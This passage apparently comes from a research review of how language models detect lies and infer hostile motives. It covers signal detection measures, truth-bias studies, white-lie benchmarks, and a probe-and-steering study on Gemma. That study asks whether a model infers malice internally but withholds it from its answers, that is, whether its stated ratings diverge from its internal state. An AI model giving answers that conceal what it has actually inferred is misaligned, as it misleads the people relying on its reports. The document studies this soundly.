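Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to favour one answer. It assumes that each scene gives the model some amount of evidence for hindering, and that the model answers "hindering" when this evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the evidence from hindering scenes and helping scenes lies on average, measured in units of its spread. The criterion, *c*, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them. As Dong, Hu and colleagues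 (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, set out, two proportions are enough to estimate both:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of hindering scenes that the model calls hindering, and F is the share of helping scenes that it calls hindering. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A positive *c* means the model leans towards "helping".

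Here are three invented models:

| | Hindering scenes called hindering | Helping scenes called hindering | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model C | 76% | 24% | 1.4 | 0 |

Models A and B both identify 40% of hinderers. A also identifies 95% of helpers, a gap of 55 points, and because it rarely mislabels a helper, its hinderer labels are informative. B labels 40% of people hinderers whether they are or not, so it identifies 60% of helpers. Its gap is only 20 points, although it cannot tell the two groups apart. Model C distinguishes helpers from hinderers as well as A does, but has no gap. Lowering A's threshold for labelling someone a hinderer would turn it into C without making it any better at understanding people.

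Real models show the same pattern on other tasks. Dong and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini on a test of when to use a software tool. Gemma's accuracy was 65% and Phi's was 64%, averaged over cases that called for the tool and cases that did not. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, whereas Phi used it on most examples, including many that did not need it.

Hasan and colleagues suggest reporting the lower of a model's two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. This exposes a model that always gives the same answer, since its floor is zero. In their study, Qwen3 0.6B reached 54.8% accuracy overall by answering "yes" almost every time, but its floor was 9.5%. But the floor cannot replace sensitivity, because models A and B both have a floor of 40%.

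### Where a lean comes from

A lean towards "helping" could be the charitable prior of the first view. An ideal observer who expects few hinderers should require more evidence before accusing anyone. For such an observer, the natural logarithm of the prior odds of helping against hindering equals d′ × *c*. For model A this is about 1.3, which gives odds of about 3.7 to 1, or a 21% prior on hindering. A model could also learn to avoid accusations because false ones do harm, or it could prefer certain words or the first option on the list. Only the preferences for words or list position are purely faults of measurement.

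Dong and colleagues reversed their questions to separate real reluctance to recommend a tool from a bias toward the word "no". They asked models whether using a given tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake. A model that is reluctant to recommend the tool should answer "no" and then "yes", whereas a model that is only biased toward "no" will give that answer both times. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four seemed reluctant mainly because of this bias. The other 12 remained reluctant after the researchers accounted for it.

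The household test could use its MOST and LEAST questions in the same way. A model biased toward the option "trying to help" should choose it under both wordings, while a model that infers the speaker is helping should choose it only under MOST. Gemini chose "trying to help" in the MOST question about the carrot and "trying to prevent" in the LEAST question about the beer. These are only two answers, but they look more like a mistaken inference about the speaker than a bias toward one option.

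### What a future test should publish

The share of the gap that measurement could explain depends on the type of question. In belief questions, wording alone could explain all of the difference that Shi and colleagues describe. In social-goal questions, wording explains none of it, unless LEAST was more common with hinderers. Poor vision could explain about a third of GPT-4o's shortfall on social goals in 2024, but none of GPT-5.4's remaining errors, because GPT-5.4 did not have to interpret any video. A bias towards answering "helping" could produce a gap of any size, and nobody can measure its effect without knowing how often models wrongly answer "hindering".

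The most useful data to publish would be counts of how often a model chose each option, separated by the speaker's motive and by MOST or LEAST. Readers could then calculate everything else, including sensitivity and criterion if they count "indifferent" as "not hindering". The formulas for these two measures give no finite result when a proportion is 0% or 100%, so *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models tell human writing from AI writing, applies a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. With this correction and 150 scenes of each kind, a model that always answered "helping" would have a sensitivity of zero and a criterion of about 2.7.

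The same study checked whether the theory fits by changing the order of the options and by telling models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Both changes should affect a model's lean but not its sensitivity. A household version could tell models what share of speakers are hinderers. It could also record how strongly a model favours each answer, as well as which one it picks. This would help because the simple formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out in both kinds of scene, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this assumption failed for every model it examined.

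The figures need margins of error too. If a model recognises 40% of 150 hinderers, the 95% margin is about eight points either way. The margin should be somewhat wider if several questions come from the same scene, since a model that misreads the scene may get all of them wrong.

Researchers could measure the effect of vision by running each question three times, once with the video, once with the list of true actions, and once with a statement that the cabinet was empty. Shi and colleagues have already released the true actions with their data. If the gap between helping and hindering remained in the third version, it could not be due to poor vision or a failure to work out what was in the cabinet.

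A future test also needs social-goal questions in which the helper is honestly mistaken. The current questions rule out honest mistakes, so a model could achieve perfect sensitivity by answering "hindering" whenever the search failed. Testing whether a model can tell a lie from an honest mistake requires cases in which Jessica sincerely believes that an empty cabinet is full. The share of these cases that the model labels "hindering" would be the most important false-accusation rate.

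## Whether models miss hostility or miss lies

In the household test, a hinderer who speaks is always lying. A model that calls her helpful may have treated her statement as true, or it may have detected the lie but inferred a kind motive. A model that misses lies should also treat flattery and false excuses as sincere, while one that misses hostility should also misjudge people who obstruct others without speaking.

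### Four cases

Three judgements about Jessica's directions are easy to confuse. They are false if the magazine is not in the cabinet. They are a lie if she believes they are false, and hostile if she gives them because she wants Kevin to end up worse off. A model can get one of these judgements right and the others wrong.

The table shows how two imaginary models would do in four cases. One believes whatever people say, and the other recognises lies but never attributes ill will.

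| Case | Model that misses lies | Model that misses hostility |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile lie:** Jessica knows the cabinet is empty and sends Kevin there to annoy him. | Wrong: she was helping. | Wrong: she must have had a good reason. |
| **Kind lie:** she thinks his poem is dreadful and says she loves it. | Wrong: she loves it. | Right |
| **Hostile act without speech:** she hides the magazine while he is out of the room. | Right | Wrong: she was tidying up. |
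| **Honest mistake:** she sincerely believes the magazine is in the cabinet. | Right | Right |

Kind lies and silent hostile acts can distinguish a model that misses hostility from one that misses lies, but hostile lies cannot. Honest mistakes test for a different fault, treating every false statement as a lie.

If a model answers that Jessica was helping, researchers could also ask it whether she believed what she told Kevin. "Yes" would mean that the model had missed the lie, and "no" that it had missed the hostility. Gemini 1.5 Pro's explanation of the beer scene looks more like a missed lie, since it doesn't address whether Jessica's answer was true.

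### Lies from strangers

In most lie-detection studies, a judge decides which statements in a set are lies. If half are lies, an unbiased judge should call about half honest. Researchers measure truth bias as the share of statements the judge calls honest, whether or not the judge is right.

Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 such judgements from people and early chatbots. People called 59% to 64% of the statements honest, depending on the prompt, and the models called 67% to 99% honest. People were right only 50% to 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

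The models labeled far more statements as lies when the prompt included how common lies were. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) reproduces the older models' combined results. These models caught about 1% of lies with a neutral question, 5% when the question mentioned possible deception, and 45% when it included the fact that half of the statements were deceptive. But false accusations also rose, from 0.25% of honest statements to 22%. Sensitivity, the d′ of signal detection theory, rose only from about 0.5 to 0.6. The models had mostly lowered their threshold for calling something a lie, as the first view would predict if their prior on honesty had been too high.

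Barkett and colleagues then tested eight newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using the same three kinds of prompt, for a total of 4,800 judgements. They mainly compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each model called honest.

| | Neutral question | Deception mentioned | Told half are fake | Average |
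|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 | 66.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5 | 69.0 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

The reasoning models classified 59.3% of reviews as honest on average, compared with 71.0% for the others. Barkett and colleagues suggest that working through intermediate steps interrupts a tendency to assume honesty. The results for the OpenAI and Anthropic pairs fit that explanation, but DeepSeek's reasoning model classified far more reviews as honest than its ordinary model did. Barkett and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are still more truth-biased than people. That conclusion is too strong, because the reasoning models' average falls within the human range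 that Markowitz and Hancock found, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified fewer than half of the reviews as honest.

A model can have less truth bias without being better at recognising lies. Averaged over the three prompts, o3 caught 65% of the fake reviews and GPT-4.1 caught 16%, but o3 also wrongly labelled 26% of honest reviews fake, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 1.0 for o3 and 1.1 for GPT-4.1. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is rough because it depends on very few false accusations, but the two models seem to have differed mainly in how readily they called a review fake.

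All of these judgements were about lying, not motive. The sample contained 50 fake reviews meant to flatter a hotel and 50 meant to damage one. The published scores combine the two kinds, so they do not show whether hostile fakes were harder to spot.

### Friends and suspected cheats

Whether a model assumes honesty can depend on what people are talking about. In 12 studies reported in *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people who were either lying or telling the truth. When people described their feelings about friends, Gemini called 71.7% of the statements honest. When people denied cheating under questioning, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.

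This suspicion did not make Gemini good at detecting lies. In one of the studies, it recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of honest statements (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*). It therefore judged 80.5% of honest statements to be lies, almost the same rate as for actual lies, and its sensitivity to the difference between lies and truth was only about 0.2. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% in a set of interviews with a realistic share of liars, because most people in such a set are honest and Gemini judged most of them to be lying.

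The earlier result came from one old model, but a larger study found a similar pattern in newer ones. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on written versions of 700 statements. For each of 39,200 judgements, they gave the model the principles of one of seven theories of deception, sometimes with passages from the relevant research. The table shows results without the passages. Its third column gives the range across four theories: Ekman's leakage approach, four-factor theory, interpersonal deception theory and information manipulation theory.

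| Statements | Honest (%) | Called honest under four theories (%) | Called honest under truth-default theory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 50 | 83–92 | 98 |
| Opinions about friends | 50 | 66–77 | 91 |
| Court testimony | 50 | 36–51 | 81 |
| Denials of cheating | 84 | 25–36 | 84 |
| Denials of cheating, full interview | 93 | 30–41 | 70 |

Under those four theories, the models tended to classify hotel reviewers as honest, although half were lying, and students accused of cheating as dishonest, although most were telling the truth. The share of statements classified as honest also depended heavily on which theory was in the prompt. Truth-default theory holds that people are mostly honest and that listeners tend to believe them, and models given this theory classified 88% of all statements as honest. The verifiability approach holds that honest people offer details that someone could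 check, and models given that theory classified only 32% as honest. Average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% with every theory. Because every prompt included a theory, the study does not show how often the models would classify statements as honest without one.

These results count against a fixed charitable default, but not against a prior that depends on the setting. A reader has reason to expect a culprit in an interrogation and good will between two people looking for a magazine. On this version of the first view, the domestic setting leads models to read Jessica's words charitably, and a model might judge the same words very differently if a detective had asked her the question. But the interrogations differ from the other statements in many ways besides the accusation. For example, a short denial may sound evasive in any setting.

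The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that training has made models reluctant to accuse anyone, because Gemini readily made serious accusations of cheating and lying. But cheating at a trivia game isn't an attempt to make someone else fail, and cheats usually lie to protect themselves. A model that readily infers self-interest could still have trouble inferring that Jessica wants Kevin to go without his magazine.

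Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the most accurate and the most trusting of the four models in the 2026 study, so a more capable model can still lean towards assuming that others are honest.

### When the liar means well

White lies, which people tell to spare someone's feelings or keep the peace, are deceptive but not hostile. If models recognised them reliably, their trouble with Jessica would more likely come from her intent to harm. Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TactfulToM* with 100 conversations containing white lies.

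In one conversation, Jamey says that he prefers casual restaurants and finds fancier ones expensive. Pearl is away making a phone call and does not hear this. When she comes back and invites everyone to a new Italian restaurant, Jamey tells her that he has to work that weekend. In the other conversations, characters also come and go, so that some of them learn the truth or the reason for the lie while the person being lied to does not.

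Liu and colleagues wrote the outlines themselves and had GPT-4o turn them into dialogue one part at a time, without asking it to write a white lie. They then asked 6,700 questions about the conversations. The two most relevant kinds here are whether what Jamey told Pearl was true and why he said it. The correct answer to the second is that he wants to decline without making her feel bad about choosing an expensive restaurant. The wrong answers are that he really has to work, has other dinner plans, or dislikes her.

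Twelve people answered questions about 15 of the conversations. They were right 92% of the time about whether a statement was true and 95% of the time about the motive. No model answered both questions correctly for even half of the lies. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two of the stronger models when they answered directly.

| Purpose of the lie | GPT-4o: is it true? | GPT-4o: why? | DeepSeek V3: is it true? | DeepSeek V3: why? |
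|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out of a social obligation | 41.7 | 11.1 | 36.1 | 25.0 |
| Preserving a belief such as Santa Claus | 100 | 100 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Comforting someone | 85.7 | 0 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Boosting someone's confidence | 43.8 | 87.5 | 43.8 | 93.8 |
| Hiding a mistake | 56.3 | 81.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 |

Some of these groups are very small, so the extreme scores are unreliable. But the results for confidence-boosting lies are what we would expect from a model that misses lies, and hostility cannot be the cause because these lies involve none. In one of them, David tells Lily that she is very talented at music after agreeing with a friend that she struggles with it. GPT-4o chose the kind motive for 87.5% of these lies but recognised only 43.8% of the statements as false. In at least 44% of cases, it chose the kind motive but failed to recognise the statement as false.

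Social excuses show a different failure, in which a model detects the lie but misreads the motive. GPT-4o recognised that 41.7% of the excuses were untrue but gave the right motive for only 11.1%, so it must have made this error in at least 30.6% of cases. One wrong answer, that Jamey disliked Pearl, would invent hostility, while another, that he had other plans, would only mistake one innocent motive for another. Liu and colleagues do not report how often models chose each wrong answer, so these errors can't yet be used to test whether models overlook or invent hostility.

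Models also detected white lies more often when the conversation openly contradicted them. When they reasoned step by step, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 both recognised 79% of false statements that another part of the conversation directly contradicted. If the conversation never stated the truth, GPT-4o recognised 61% and DeepSeek only 35%. Jessica's lie is directly contradicted if the model has read that the cabinet is empty, but it is closer to the second case if the model has to infer this from Kevin's behaviour.

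Choosing from a list of motives was also much easier than supplying one. DeepSeek V3 got 75% of the multiple-choice motive questions right when it reasoned step by step. When it had to explain the motive in its own words, it got 26% to 36% right, depending on how Liu and colleagues matched its answers to the options. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question about Jessica may likewise overstate how well a model would recognise her motive unprompted.

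So models miss lies even when the liar is kind, and a tendency to assume good will cannot be the whole problem, though it may be part of it. The right answer to every motive question in *TactfulToM* is a kind one, so a model that always assumed good will would often score well on those questions. Testing whether hostility adds to the difficulty would require rewriting the conversations so that David praises Lily's playing in the hope that she will embarrass herself at a concert, while keeping the false statement and the evidence against it the same.

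### Hostile acts without speech

None of the lie-detection studies includes someone who silently obstructs another person. The household test does, in its 75 scenes without conversation, but Shi and colleagues do not report how well models identified hindering in those scenes.

Two other findings suggest that lies are not the only difficulty. GPT-4o did worse with the obstructive agents on Bortoletto and colleagues' grid, even though those agents do not lie. However, it had to predict their behaviour rather than recognise their motive. In Wu and Shi's study, models underestimated a whistleblower's malice when asked about motive rather than honesty.

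A direct test could compare two versions of an event in the same apartment. Kevin wants the magazine and has gone to make coffee. In one version, Jessica silently moves it from the table to a high shelf. In the other, she leaves it on the table but tells him it is on the shelf. In both versions, the model would learn that she knew what he wanted and where he would look. If it recognised hindering only in the silent version, its difficulty would be with the lie. If it called her helpful in both, it would be missing the hostility. Each version would also need a matching one in which she means well, so that a model could not succeed by always answering "hindering".

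### Honest mistakes

To tell whether Jessica is lying or misremembering, a model has to compare what she says with what she believes, not just with what is in the cabinet. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested whether models could make this distinction.

Participants wrote arguments in German or English for a given claim, such as that camels store water in their humps, and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer did not believe the claim, so the collection includes deceptive arguments for true claims as well as sincere arguments for false ones. In later versions of the task, participants reported their belief both before and after writing, because arguing for a claim might persuade them of it.

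The simplest prompt told models that an author might hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than accuracy. Even so, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini called most of the arguments honest. When told to reason step by step, the smaller models shifted towards "deceptive". One of them got its best score by calling every argument deceptive, because most arguments in the set were. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B favoured "honest" with or without step-by-step reasoning. More reasoning or a larger model changed which answer models favoured, but neither made them much better than chance at recognising whether an author believed the argument.

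Velutharambath and colleagues also grouped the reasons Mistral 7B gave for its mistakes. When it labelled a deceptive writer honest, it often cited the accuracy of the claims. When it labelled an honest writer deceptive, its most common reason was that the writer had misrepresented facts or science. In both cases it judged the claim rather than the writer. Like UserHarness's rule for social goals, this shortcut would work in the household test. Elsewhere, it would label Jessica deceptive for every honest mistake, and honest if she tried to mislead Kevin but accidentally sent him to the right place.

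Poor scores on these arguments do not necessarily mean that models are bad at understanding people, because the text may contain no sign of what the writer believed. Velutharambath and colleagues found that features researchers often treat as signs of lying, such as vague wording or fewer details, had almost no relation to whether an argument was deceptive. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) combined results from 3,653 purpose-built lie detectors and estimated that even these average only 74.4% accuracy when half of the statements are lies. Detectors based on large language models were no better than simpler ones. The 74.4% figure is uncertain because only about one in eight of the research reports they reviewed used statements that someone could fully verify.

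Jessica should be easier to judge than these strangers, because the question includes what she knew and a model does not have to infer her sincerity from her wording.

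## Whether hostile motives are missing inside the model or withheld from its answers

When a model calls Jessica helpful, it may never have inferred that she wanted Kevin to fail, or it may have inferred this and withheld it because later training taught it to avoid accusing people. Both cases can produce the same answer, so a rating of 1 out of 6 for "Jessica wanted to harm Kevin" does not show which one occurred. Asking the model to explain its rating does not reliably settle this, because a model's stated reasons often differ from what determined its answer.

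The two faults need different remedies. If a model infers a hostile motive but leaves it out of its answer, better questions might bring it out. If the model never infers the motive, training it to mention malice more often would only teach it to make unfounded accusations.

Researchers have to look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, to tell whether a hostile motive is missing inside the model or withheld from its answers. Wu and Shi did this for a whistleblower's motives in November 2026.

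### A whistleblower's motives

In their scenario, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for services that patients never received, and a colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out. Depending on the version, Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers then rate 12 statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6. Three statements are about duty (he "wanted to do the right thing"), three about concern for others ("wanted to help others"), three about self-interest ("wanted to benefit themselves") and three about intent to harm ("wanted to humiliate others").

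The human ratings came from two samples that Brotzeller and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. In one, 125 people read about the fraud as a recent event in their own team. In the other, 742 people read a version in which they had heard about it some time afterwards. Wu and Shi gave the same scenario to Google's Gemma 4 12B and to four Claude models from Anthropic: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. For each version, each model answered as 200 invented respondents whose ages and genders resembled those of the human participants.

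The table shows how far the models' ratings were above or below the human ones when Bauer reported the fraud.

| Motive | Gemma 4 12B | Four Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | −0.08 to +1.36 | Within 0.4 of people, except +0.47 to +1.21 when he went to the newspaper |
| Concern for others | +0.87 to +1.16 | +0.59 to +1.59 |
| Self-interest | −1.24 to −0.87 | −1.46 to −0.10 |
| Intent to harm | −0.97 to −0.47 | −1.71 to −0.08 |

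Gemma's ratings did not favor everyone. When Bauer kept quiet, the model rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* includes earlier ratings from five other models, which mostly missed an intent to harm that people noticed. In the smaller human sample, people rated Bauer's intent to harm 0.66 points higher when he reported the fraud than when he kept quiet, and rated his concern for others about the same. They seem to have seen the report partly as an act against Schmitt. All five models rated his concern for others higher when he reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while their ratings of his intent to harm changed little or inconsistently.

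### Comparing internal states with answers

A linear probe is a classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned from examples and adds the results. A high total indicates that the property is present.

To train a probe for each motive, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating the motive. In one event, Tom tells his landlord that the tenant upstairs keeps a dog, which the lease forbids. He does so for one of four reasons:

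- He believes people should respect the rules.
- He is worried about the dog, which is alone all day.
- He hopes the tenant will have to move, so that he can have the larger flat.
- He wants to get the tenant into trouble after an argument about noise.

All four versions mention the argument, the larger flat and the lonely dog, so only the last sentence reveals the motive. Wu and Shi also wrote versions that deny the hostile motive, to check that the probe was not just reacting to words like "trouble". Three volunteers who judged the motives in the texts agreed with the intended answer 98% of the time.

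The researchers then ran Gemma on the whistleblower scenario and took two measurements just before it gave its rating. The internal reading is the probe's score. The expressed reading is the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If it assigned 80% to "1" and 20% to "2", the expressed reading would be 1.2.

Probe scores and ratings are in different units, so Wu and Shi converted both to a common scale:

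reading = (value for the scenario − average for texts stating the opposite motive) ÷ (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite motive)

A reading of 1 means the scenario scores as high as texts that state the motive outright, and 0 means it scores like texts that state the opposite. Here, the opposite of duty is intent to harm, and the opposite of concern for others is self-interest.

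Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemma's average rating for intent to harm is 3.5 for texts that state a hostile motive and 1.0 for texts that state duty as the motive. If it rates Bauer 1.5, its expressed reading is (1.5 − 1.0) ÷ (3.5 − 1.0) = 0.2. An internal reading of 0.7 would then suggest that Gemma withheld a hostile motive from its answer, while 0.2 would suggest that its rating matched what it had inferred.

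### Missing malice and added virtue

Before the main run, Wu and Shi registered that they would use the versions involving the compliance department and the authorities to decide the question. The table shows Gemma's readings for both.

| Motive | Compliance department: internal | Compliance department: expressed | Authorities: internal | Authorities: expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
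| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The ratings for duty and concern for others were well above the internal readings. Gemma even rated duty higher for Bauer than for characters whose texts state that motive outright. The differences for self-interest and intent to harm were not statistically significant. Wu and Shi conclude that malice is already missing inside the model, and that the model adds the extra virtue when it answers.

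A low internal reading means little if the probe cannot detect malice. When the researchers added that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt, the internal reading for intent to harm rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence giving Bauer a reason to resent Schmitt, without stating his motive, raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the expressed reading by 0.20. Both readings also rose to about 0.5 in the version where Bauer went to the newspaper, which was the version in which people suspected the most malice.

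The case against withholding is weaker for intent to harm than this summary suggests. The expressed reading was 0.12 below the internal one in the first version and 0.15 below it in the second. Wu and Shi's 95% intervals for these differences run from −0.12 to 0.06 and from −0.15 to 0.06, so each estimate lies at the lower end of its interval. This can happen when resampling, the method used to calculate the intervals, shifts the results in one direction. Another standard method corrects for this by reflecting each interval around its estimate, which gives about −0.30 to −0.12 and −0.36 to −0.15. Both of these intervals exclude zero.

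Taken at face value, the two differences equal 0.3 to 0.4 points on the six-point scale. Gemma rated intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, so a modest amount of withholding could explain much of the gap.

Gemma also understated malice in at least one version where the text said outright that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt. The internal reading was at least 0.90 in every version, but the expressed reading was as low as 0.52 in one.

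The self-interest probe has a different problem. When Wu and Shi added that Bauer and Schmitt were competing for the same position, Gemma's expressed reading for self-interest rose by 0.50, but the internal reading rose by only 0.03. Gemma had evidently taken the rivalry into account, but the probe did not detect this. A low reading from this probe is therefore poor evidence that Gemma inferred no self-interest.

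### Motives in the model's own words

Rating tasks list every motive for the model, including hostile ones it might never produce on its own. To find out which motives it would mention unprompted, Wu and Shi used a similar scenario about Stephan, an insurance employee whose colleagues have given customers misleading advice. In the earlier study, 201 people had explained in their own words why he reported it or kept quiet. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then classified the motives in all the answers without being told which came from people.

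People named a hostile motive in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, depending on the version, compared with 0% to 1% for Gemma. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair, the figure was 0% to 7%.

Gemma's answers were cut off after one sentence, so it had less room to mention a second motive. But in the version where Stephan reported the problem internally, people and Gemma each named about 1.7 kinds of motive per answer, and Gemma still never named a hostile one.

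The grudge result rules out a blanket refusal to attribute malice. The model could still represent malice internally and mention it only when the text gives some justification. Free-text answers can't exclude this, because they are outputs too. The internal readings are better evidence on this point, since the grudge raised them along with the ratings.

Whether Gemma exaggerates duty may also depend on how someone asks. When Stephan reported the problem internally or to the regulator, people named duty in 72% to 74% of free-text answers, while Gemma named it in 35%. In the ratings, Gemma was about as likely as people to see duty, or more likely.

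### Steering the ratings

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Steering helps to check whether the model uses it, by adding a vector to the model's internal activations and seeing how its answers change. For each motive, Wu and Shi took the average activations for texts stating it and subtracted the average for texts stating its opposite. They multiplied this difference by a factor, α, and added the result to Gemma's activations at the 33rd of its 48 layers, just before it answered.

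They steered self-interest and intent to harm upward, and duty and concern for others downward, until the rating for the steered motive matched the human average. The starting gaps in the table are averages over all four versions of the scenario.

| Motive steered | Starting gap from people | α needed | Effect on the other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm, up | −0.70 | 0.88 | Self-interest rose almost to the human level; concern for others went from 0.53 to 0.78 too high |
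| Self-interest, up | −0.89 | 0.92 | Intent to harm rose almost to the human level; concern for others went from 0.53 to 1.15 too high |
| Concern for others, down | +0.53 | 0.27 | Self-interest fell to 1.02 too low and intent to harm to 0.77 too low; duty hardly changed |
| Duty, down | +0.37 | 0.90 | Concern for others fell to 0.81 too low; self-interest and intent to harm also fell |

No single change reproduced the human profile. Wu and Shi describe the shifts as affecting good or bad motives in general rather than one specific motive. That would explain why self-interest and intent to harm rose together, but not why concern for others also rose.

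Another possibility is that steering partly changed how readily Gemma agreed with any statement. Each upward push raised several ratings, and each downward push lowered several. The vectors could easily carry such a tendency because of how they were made. Those for intent to harm, for example, came from prompts asking whether someone wanted to harm others, where one set of texts called for agreement and the other for disagreement. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a related vector in an earlier experiment by Wu and Shi changed the rating for intent to harm but left the rating for a statement about helping others almost unchanged.

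Steering is also weaker evidence for the probe than it may seem, because the direction that changed Gemma's answers was different from the one that supplied the internal readings. When Wu and Shi steered along the probe's own direction, the ratings barely moved until the steering was so strong that Gemma stopped answering with a digit.

Unlike the ratings for the other motives, duty's rating hardly changed until α reached 0.8, then fell from 0.26 above the human level to 0.80 below it at α = 1. Wu and Shi link this threshold to the extra duty appearing only in the answer. But *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports similar abrupt transitions when prompts are combined with steering, so thresholds may be common in steering rather than specific to duty.

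### Limits of the measurement

Wu and Shi could examine the activations of only one model, Gemma. The four Claude models gave similar ratings, but the cause could be different, and outsiders cannot see their activations to check. A model with more safety training than Gemma might infer hostile motives that Gemma does not, then leave them out of its answers.

A linear probe also finds only information that lies along a single direction in the activations. Gemma could represent malice in a more complicated way, or at another point in the text. The intent-to-harm probe met the researchers' standards only from layer 27 onwards, and they applied it only where Gemma was about to answer. If Gemma represented Bauer's motive as hostile while processing the story but no longer did by that point, the probe would miss it. Because the probe was trained on prompts containing questions about intent to harm,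 it may also partly detect the answer Gemma is about to give. The probe's reading and Gemma's answer would then agree even if the model had suppressed the motive earlier. The probes do more than copy the answer, though, because their readings for duty and concern for others differed from Gemma's answers.

Gemma also had to answer as an invented member of the public would, so it may have inferred that Bauer had little concern for others and still predicted that a typical respondent would credit him with plenty. The extra virtue would then reflect a prediction about other people's judgments rather than flattery of Bauer.

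Most importantly, the scenario has no correct answer. Bauer's motives are whatever readers take them to be, and people may be too quick to suspect whistleblowers. The study shows that Gemma is more charitable than people, but not that Gemma is wrong.

### Where the bias is learned

Finding that a motive is absent from the model does not explain why it is absent. Gemma may never have learned to suspect whistleblowers, or later training may have removed the suspicion itself.

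Wu and Shi tried to separate these possibilities by running the version of Gemma that Google releases without this later training, known as instruction training. But that version's average ratings for texts stating a motive and texts stating the opposite were at most 0.50 points apart, compared with at least 2.32 for the finished model. Because the difference was so small, the researchers could not tell whether the gap between internal and expressed readings had changed.

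The earlier version's internal readings for intent to harm were no higher than the finished model's, but only two layers passed the checks for this motive, and none did for self-interest or concern for others. The comparison therefore doesn't show where the weak signs of self-interest come from, or whether instruction training taught Gemma to exaggerate virtue, the part of the bias that looks most like a learned way of answering.

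Research on other biases points towards pretraining as the source. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined 32 cognitive biases by swapping instruction data between models with different patterns of bias. Pretraining shaped those patterns more than the instruction data did. A similar swap could test charity towards whistleblowers, if researchers had a measure that worked on both models.

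### Intentions that models represent but do not act on

Withholding is plausible because models can represent an intention and still respond as if they had missed it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied messages from people who shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. The last part of each message was identical, so a probe applied there had to rely on what the model had carried forward from the earlier part.

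The probe identified the sender's wish almost perfectly in all six models. Yet when senders wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, left out unsolicited feedback only 65% of the time. Steering raised this to 98%, and an explicit instruction to 93%. Three of the six models had this problem, while the others usually responded as the sender wished. Probes also worked on two models before instruction training, so those models had learned to represent the wish from ordinary text.

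Kwon's senders all had harmless wishes, and Qwen failed to use the information about what they wanted rather than concealing it. A model that overlooks Jessica's hostility could have the same fault, which is different from noticing malice and not mentioning it out of politeness.

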